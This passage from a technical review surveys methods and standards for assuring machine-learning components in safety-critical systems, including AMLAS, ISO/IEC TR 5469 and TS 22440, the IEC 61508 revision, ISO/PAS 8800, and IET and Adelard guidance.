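AMLAS starts from hazards, as the York researchers wanted. Engineers first analyse the whole system and decide what the network must do to keep it safe. In one example, an object detector must identify pedestrians on or near a crossing, in their correct positions, when the car is 50 metres away. Engineers can set less demanding requirements for the network if a conventional component provides a backup or a person checks the output, so an advisory role is one of several ways to relax them. However, Hawkins and colleagues warned that the requirements must allow for automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's answer too readily.

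Developers then translate the requirement into measurable limits for the network itself. For example, the box around a pedestrian may be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains the whole person. In other examples, the network must place a feature within 5 pixels of its true position and detect people with an accuracy of at least 0.93. Developers must also set robustness requirements, such as recognising people in any pose.

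This is more precise than York's goal that a network should perform its function "safely", and it ties each measurement to a hazard more systematically than Aston did. But someone still has to justify the numbers. In another example, a pedestrian detector is right in 80% of frames, and the car acts on the majority result over several frames. If errors were independent, the majority of five frames would be right 94% of the time, but errors in consecutive frames tend to cluster.

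#### Data

Like the Aston group, Hawkins and colleagues treat data as something developers must specify and control. They require developers to consider whether the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, and to record how they collected and altered them. For a road-sign classifier, 43 signs, seven times of day, seven types of weather and eight levels of obstruction give 16,856 combinations. Developers can list the combinations missing from the data and explain why each gap is acceptable.

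They criticised a system for predicting kidney failure because 93.6% of its training data came from men. Questar, the sleep monitor, was trained only on healthy young women. AMLAS would also have required its developers to justify that choice in the safety argument, where a reviewer could challenge it.

AMLAS also separates the test data more strictly. Developers use one dataset to build the network and another to test it. A third, the verification data, is hidden from them, which makes it harder to fit the network to the final test. The people who collect the verification data look for realistic conditions in which the network might fail, such as fog, rain and ice together. Because these cases are deliberately difficult, the failure rate measured on them is not the failure rate in service.

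#### Learning and verification

AMLAS differs most from the earlier York work during training. In the W lifecycle, analysts inserted rules, then extracted and examined them between training rounds. AMLAS has no rule insertion and no hazard analysis of extracted rules, but it does require a detailed safety analysis of the network's outputs, which analysts feed back into the assessment of the whole system. Hazard analysis therefore continues during development but no longer depends on examining what the network has learned.

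Repairs are therefore less direct. If a network fails on images taken in bright sunlight, developers collect more sunny images, retrain it and test it again, whereas York's analysts could have edited the faulty rule. Hawkins and colleagues acknowledged that it is hard to know how to change a model to fix a problem found in testing.

Under AMLAS, the verification team must be sufficiently independent of the developers and must check every safety requirement by testing or proof. The Aston guidelines had largely left proof aside. AMLAS accepts it but requires developers to justify that the proved property represents the real requirement, because a proof of local robustness, for example, gives little information about performance in rain.

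Hawkins and colleagues also settled the earlier dispute over process evidence in Aston's favour. Test results and proofs support the argument that the network meets its requirements, while records of how developers handled the data and training give a reviewer reasons to trust those results.

#### Deployment

Before deployment, engineers list the errors they expect from the network and design the system to tolerate them. They also design it to check, during operation, that the assumptions behind the safety case still hold. For instance, if a pedestrian detector was trained only for daylight, the car must measure the light and return control to a human driver when it gets too dark. A car without a driver would need another way to reach a safe state.

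An advisory role can also be a temporary stage for gathering evidence. In one example, a hospital uses a system for six months to help diagnose eye disease, while clinicians make the decisions. In a "shadow deployment", the new system runs alongside the one in control without affecting it. Both approaches produce realistic test cases at little risk. However, clinicians who see the network's answer first may be influenced by it, so their agreement is weaker evidence that the answer is right.

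AMLAS requires developers to repeat the deployment stage after an update, so it drops York's hope that a network could keep learning in service within limits approved in advance. It supplies much of the supporting argument that York left undeveloped in 2003, but it assumes that engineers have set the system's safety requirements correctly and leaves others to argue that the test environment represents the real one.

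### Technical report 5469 and the revision of IEC 61508

AMLAS is guidance from a university, and developers in many industries also have to satisfy IEC 61508 or a standard derived from it. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence. Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469), published on 8 January 2024, was the first attempt by the international standards bodies to connect AI with functional safety in general. As a technical report, it provides information but sets no requirements that a developer could claim to meet.

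India adopted the text unchanged in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). It classifies AI in two ways. The usage level describes how the AI can affect the final system, and the technology class describes how well developers can justify it:

- Class I is technology that developers can justify under existing functional safety standards.
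- Class II does not fully fit those standards, but developers can identify other methods that give it the necessary properties.
- Class III is technology for which nobody can yet identify adequate methods.

The class depends on how well people understand the model as well as on the type of program. A model based on a known physical relationship between a few measurements might belong to class I. A deep network that detects pedestrians would probably be class II at best, because its task has no complete scientific description.

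For technology that does not fit existing standards, TR 5469 divides the work into acquiring data, deriving knowledge from the data and from people, and processing new inputs to produce outputs. Developers set acceptance criteria for each stage. The report also describes supervision functions that keep a system within safe limits, much as IEC 61508's safety bag does. It lists the lack of a specification written in advance among the obstacles to verification, a problem Morgan and Austin had identified in 1995.

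ISO and IEC are turning this information into requirements in a planned technical specification, TS 22440. DIN, the German standards institute, gives the scope of Part 1 in *Artificial intelligence* as AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect against AI, and AI used to develop safety functions. The original plan was to publish in 2026, but ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which contains worked examples, was still a committee draft that spring, and comments on it closed on 11 April.

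The delay matters because the third edition of IEC 61508 relies on TS 22440. A 2025 draft from BSI, Britain's standards body, applied IEC 61508 directly to class I. For class II, it required developers to follow TS 22440 as well. It did not list class III. The final draft of Part 1 keeps the idea, since IEC describes AI there as a "software technology class". Voting on that draft closed on 13 November 2026, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. Until then, the 2010 edition remains in force, including its old entry on AI fault correction.

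The new approach is a clear improvement because it classifies a particular technology by whether developers can justify it, instead of rating a single use of AI. It also allows networks in safety functions, at least in principle. But a class II developer still has to show that the alternative methods work, and the classification does not provide that evidence.

### Road vehicles

The car industry has gone further in writing its own guidance. *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800), which ISO published in December 2024, covers safety-related AI in mass-produced road vehicles other than mopeds. It describes properties that developers can use to argue that a vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. It concentrates on machine learning but does not go into the details of deep networks. Companies are already using it, as Qualcomm's dataset lifecycle shows.

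ISO/PAS 8800 is a 2024 publicly available specification, a type of document that can precede a full international standard. Carmakers can already follow it. ISO has begun developing it into a full standard, and registered the first two parts on 7 October 2026. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* will define the terms, and *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* will set general requirements and a safety lifecycle for any kind of AI. Later parts can add requirements for particular methods, such as machine learning.

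### British advice on safety functions

*The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), from Britain's Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), draws a three-step rule from TR 5469 for engineers to use while these standards are unfinished. Developers should apply existing functional safety standards wherever they can. Where they can't, they should find equivalent safety principles and justify the equivalence. If that also fails, they should keep the AI out of areas that affect safety, for example by adding independent safeguards or having a person oversee it.

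These steps set no maximum SIL, but in practice the evidence required makes it harder to justify giving a function to a network as the SIL gets stricter. IET considers testing alone unlikely to demonstrate the failure rates that functional safety standards require, and wants analysis to support the tests.

The IET expects many systems to need a protective layer of fixed rules that keeps the AI within safe limits. It doubts that AI can be trusted to replace conventional safety systems, and it warns that AI elsewhere in a plant can cause those systems to be needed more often. If a shutdown system fails once in 100 demands and the plant needs it once every ten years, an accident would occur about once in 1,000 years. If a new neural controller's mistakes triggered the same shutdown system once a year, an accident would occur about once in 100 years. A network outside the safety function can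 therefore still need a safety assessment.

The guidance is not opposed to AI, since a network may detect a danger that no conventional system can, and an occasional wrong answer may then be acceptable. IET says developers must make that argument for the system as a whole, because the network's own error rate cannot show whether it makes the system safer.

The safety consultancy Adelard wrote *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026) for Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation. The report looks for ways to allow AI in operations that affect nuclear material. It recommends analysing the whole system, including the people in it, before concentrating on the AI component. An engineer would first work out what happens to the plant if the network is wrong, and use the network only where the rest of the system can tolerate its unreliability.

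Adelard also thinks that assuring a network that keeps learning in service is probably infeasible in most cases, because someone would have to show that every possible change in its behaviour was safe. The report therefore generally assumes that training ends before deployment. IET finds learning during operation inconsistent with existing standards, which require engineers to assess and recheck every change before the system returns to use. For lower-risk applications, IET suggests letting a separate copy learn and checking each change before introducing it.

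Adelard notes that many proposed nuclear applications are in design and maintenance, where the output may be easier for people to check. During operation, staff may have to act as "intelligent supervisors" who recognise when the AI is going wrong, which makes an advisory role demanding. If a network gives dangerous advice in 1% of cases and operators catch nine out of ten of these mistakes, one case in 1,000 ends in a dangerous decision. If years of good advice make the operators less watchful and they catch only half, the rate rises to one in 200, even though the network is unchanged and a person still makes the final decision.
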